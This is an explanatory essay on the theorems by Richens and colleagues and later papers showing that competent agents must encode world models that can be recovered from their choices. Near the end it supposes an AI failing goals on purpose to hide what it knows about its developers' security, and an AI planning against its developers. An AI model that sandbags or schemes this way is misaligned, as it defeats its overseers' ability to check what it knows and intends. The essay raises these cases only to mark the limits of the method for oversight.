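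The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next time step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of these simple goals, or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, on every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

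The recovery procedure uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot often has to push a door that sticks, and the door opens 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice:

- press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times; or
- press the green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

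The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so a good robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. The experimenter raises *k* until the robot switches from green to red.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

An optimal robot switches at 7, and 7 out of 10 gives the right estimate. A robot with a failure rate of up to 20% must also switch there, because at every *k* the worse button's chance of success is less than 80% of the better one's. If the failure rate can be as high as 50%, either button is acceptable at 6 and at 7, so the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 60%, 70% or 80%. The experimenter repeats this for every state, action and outcome.

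More pushes give a better estimate but make the goal deeper. Each push adds two steps, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result, and pressing the button adds one more. If *P* is the true probability, *P̂* the estimate and *n* the goal depth, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For the sticking door, this gives the following limits on the error.

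| Pushes | Goal depth | Failure rate up to 20% | Failure rate up to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With ten times as many pushes, the limit on the error is about a third as large. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must carry accurate information if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. At a depth of 20,001, its error on the door is at most 0.014.

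The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, an agent with a 20% failure rate at depth 201 can be wrong about its probability by 0.0035, three and a half times the true value. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still know almost nothing about a rare accident.

### When an agent needs no model

The table gives no figure for a depth of 1 because the formula breaks down there. Richens and colleagues proved that a better formula would not help. If an agent only has goals that it must achieve with its next action, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, even when it is optimal at all of those goals.

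Someone choosing between two keys only has to know which is more likely to open the lock. The choice is the same whether the chances are 70% and 60% or 2% and 1%. The proof uses an even simpler case in which every action has the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Deeper goals force the agent to compare different numbers of successes and failures, and those comparisons reveal the probabilities themselves. The Gooder Regulator theorem relies on variety of tasks in a similar way.

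A single long-term goal doesn't require much knowledge either, and a world model becomes unavoidable only when the agent can handle many goals. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the optimal policy for one reward function carries *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of such an environment can have 1,900 independent probabilities, since each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1.

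Comparing their two theorems, Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent needs to know less to handle new goals than to handle a changed environment. If rain and traffic jams always appear in the same time step, a courier can plan any delivery without knowing which causes the other. The courier needs to know that only if the environment changes, for example through a ban on cars.

### The experiment

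To test the recovery procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. They then recovered the transition probabilities using a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the sticking door, a good robot would rather bet on three openings in a row (34%) than on one failure (30%), but would choose one failure over four openings in a row (24%). Those two choices place the door's chance of opening between 68% and 72%.

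The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 5,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Giving the agent more experience improved the estimates more than using deeper goals did. Beyond a depth of about 100, deeper goals hardly helped, presumably because the procedure was already recovering the agent's beliefs accurately and the remaining errors were in those beliefs.

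All the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 100% and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and as agents became able to handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate, its average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

But every agent in the experiment was built around a world model, estimating transition probabilities from experience and using them to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment was a fair test of whether choices can reveal a model already known to be there. It didn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without a world model will acquire one.

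### Average performance and hidden states

Two papers from early 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes allowed agents to choose at random. The failure rate must then stay below 50%, because an agent that picks a button by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proved that bets between a run of successes and a run of failures are enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. The error then shrinks roughly like (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original theorem.

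Cifuentes calls the extension to hidden states counterintuitive. If every room in a building looks the same to the robot, it never knows where it is. It can still do as well as possible on the betting goals by pressing the right button and then wandering at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually push the door often enough. It needs to know how often the door opens, but not where the door is, and it can even achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes notes that the result may not hold if slow success counts for less. If the goals concern only what the robot can observe, an optimal robot may not need to know the true probabilities at all.

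This also shows that the goals in the original theorem's proof mainly test whether an agent knows how likely different outcomes are, and hardly test whether it can navigate its environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, uses bets about future observations instead, which works better when states are hidden. It also replaces the worst case with an average over a set of tests. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems and credits Wentworth with the style of argument, so the programme had some influence on this outside work.

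Suppose the right bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. An agent that makes the wrong bet a fraction *w* of the time wins 0.8 − 0.6*w* of its bets, so it falls short of the best possible 80% by a fraction 0.6*w*/0.8 = 0.75*w*. If the average shortfall on such bets is at most 3%, the agent makes the wrong bet at most 4% of the time.

Nayebi derives a result about memory from this. Suppose the robot can reach a door by two routes, and the view is the same either way. The door opens 80% of the time after one route and 20% after the other. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the routes has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average shortfall is at least 37.5%. A robot with a smaller shortfall must remember which route it took. The guarantee is weaker for distinctions that seldom matter. The regulator that merged storms with a falling barometer lost very little by it, so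 a theorem about average performance doesn't rule it out.

Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below 50%. To estimate the probability, Nayebi compares each event with lotteries that have different chances of winning, which play the same role as the varying ticket price in the Gooder Regulator example. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

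The paper has two further results that bear on Wentworth's 2021 list. The first is that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember no more than the tests require, their memories must be the same except for relabelling. This resembles the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions, but it depends on both agents facing the same tests and storing nothing extra. The second, which Nayebi describes as "informational modularity", is that when tests come in separate blocks, the memory keeps the distinctions each block requires. A network in which everything connects to everything could do that too, so the result doesn't show that the network has separate parts, as the modularity project hoped to prove.

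Work on language models has been more practical. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem but starts from the limits of language models as full world models. It studies partial models based on affordances, the actions a situation makes possible, to make search more efficient.

### How far tolerance of regret answers the optimality objection

These theorems handle the optimality objection better than most of the earlier ones. They assume that a particular agent performs well on particular tasks, not that training finds the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues note that people can measure competence, whereas earlier theories assumed that agents have world models or rational preferences. The theorems apply however the agent became competent, and whether or not a better one exists.

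The 2025 theorem still requires a minimum level of success on every goal it uses, and the agents in its own experiment didn't reach it. Richens and colleagues note that a realistic agent could be very good at some goals and fail completely at others. Most of this objection is answered by the fact that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals for each transition, and that Nayebi's version needs only a good average.

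A practical difficulty is that an agent's failure rate depends on how well the best possible agent would do, which people often don't know. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't be far from the best, but the most informative bets are close to even odds, where the best possible agent succeeds only about half the time. In the sticking-door example, judging whether the robot chose well at *k* = 7 requires knowing roughly how often the door opens, which is what the procedure is meant to find out.

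The theorems also leave out the selection process. If training kept only agents that do well on deep and varied goals, every agent it kept would carry a world model. The theorems don't show whether training rewards achieving such goals, or whether it can find an agent that achieves them. A developer can avoid both questions by testing the finished agent, but then the theorem describes that agent and doesn't predict what training will produce.

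### Are the conclusions too weak?

In 2021 Rohin Shah doubted that a theorem of this kind could show that an AI's intelligence alone would lead to catastrophe. A stronger version of this objection is that the theorems' conclusions are too weak to constrain dangerous AI at all. The DeepMind theorems are a good test of the stronger objection because their conclusions are among the most definite anyone has proved.

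The experimenter recovers the world model from the agent's behaviour, so the model needn't be a separate part of the agent or something a person could recognise by inspecting its internals. A giant lookup table that always chose the right action would yield the same probabilities as a planner. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the agent structure problem by the criteria Wentworth set in 2022. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

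This is still much more than the good regulator theorem established. Under some definitions, a doorstop has a "model", but nobody could use it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the theorems behind expected utility, which can assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts at random. Their procedure returns numbers that match the real environment and that someone could use to run a simulation.

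They also see advantages in working from behaviour. Interpretability researchers usually train a separate tool, called a probe, to read facts out of a network's internal activity. It can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe, and the probe may need retraining whenever the network changes. The recovery procedure needs no training and no access to the network's internals, and it works for every agent that meets the conditions. Since a network's behaviour depends on its internal activity, the theorem also implies that the information must be there. This gives interpretability researchers a reason to look for it, though it may be very hard to read.

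Richens and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can understate what an agent knows, since an agent might have an excellent model and plan badly with it. They don't discuss deliberate concealment, but it would have the same effect. An AI that wanted to hide what it knew about its developers' security could fail the relevant goals on purpose, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. The procedure therefore works only if the agent is trying to do well, and it can't establish that the agent is honest.

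Nothing follows about what an agent wants, either. In the 2025 set-up, the experimenter supplies the goal and the agent pursues it. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a model and a policy. Their procedure derives the model from a policy and a goal, so it can't uncover a hidden goal because the user must already know it. A helpful agent and a treacherous one would each need a world model, and the two models could be identical.

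The environment must also be finite, unchanging and, in the original theorem, fully visible. Even a finite environment can have too many probabilities to recover. The one in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000. A control panel with 30 on-off switches has about a billion states, so with five actions it would have nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ probabilities, more than any experimenter could ask about. Richens and colleagues call for more scalable procedures that work in more general environments.

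They do think the result is useful for safety. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the world, for example to check a plan's consequences before an AI carries it out. Richens and Everitt add that formal definitions of harm, deception and intent need a causal model as well. Critics have doubted that such proposals are practical, because people can't build good enough models of complicated systems, and agents may become capable in domains their supervisors don't understand. If the theorems apply, a capable agent already contains such a model, and people could extract it. The model also becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals, which is when supervision matters most.

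This is a reasonable hope, but it goes beyond what they have proved. The recovered model is accurate about common events but may be wrong about rare ones, including the rare disasters that a safety check has to cover. It also consists of probabilities for moving between states that the experimenter has already defined, so if an agent understands a situation in terms its supervisors lack, the supervisors won't know which questions to ask.

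The theorems constrain dangerous AI most directly by limiting what it can do without knowledge of its environment. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can't reliably achieve long-term goals in a domain unless it can learn how that domain works. An AI that could carry out a long plan against its developers, and adapt when something went wrong, would therefore need accurate knowledge of how they and their systems respond. Developers could try to limit that knowledge or test for it. But an AI that is useful for long projects inside a company will need much of the same knowledge, so finding it wouldn't tell developers whether the AI was dangerous.
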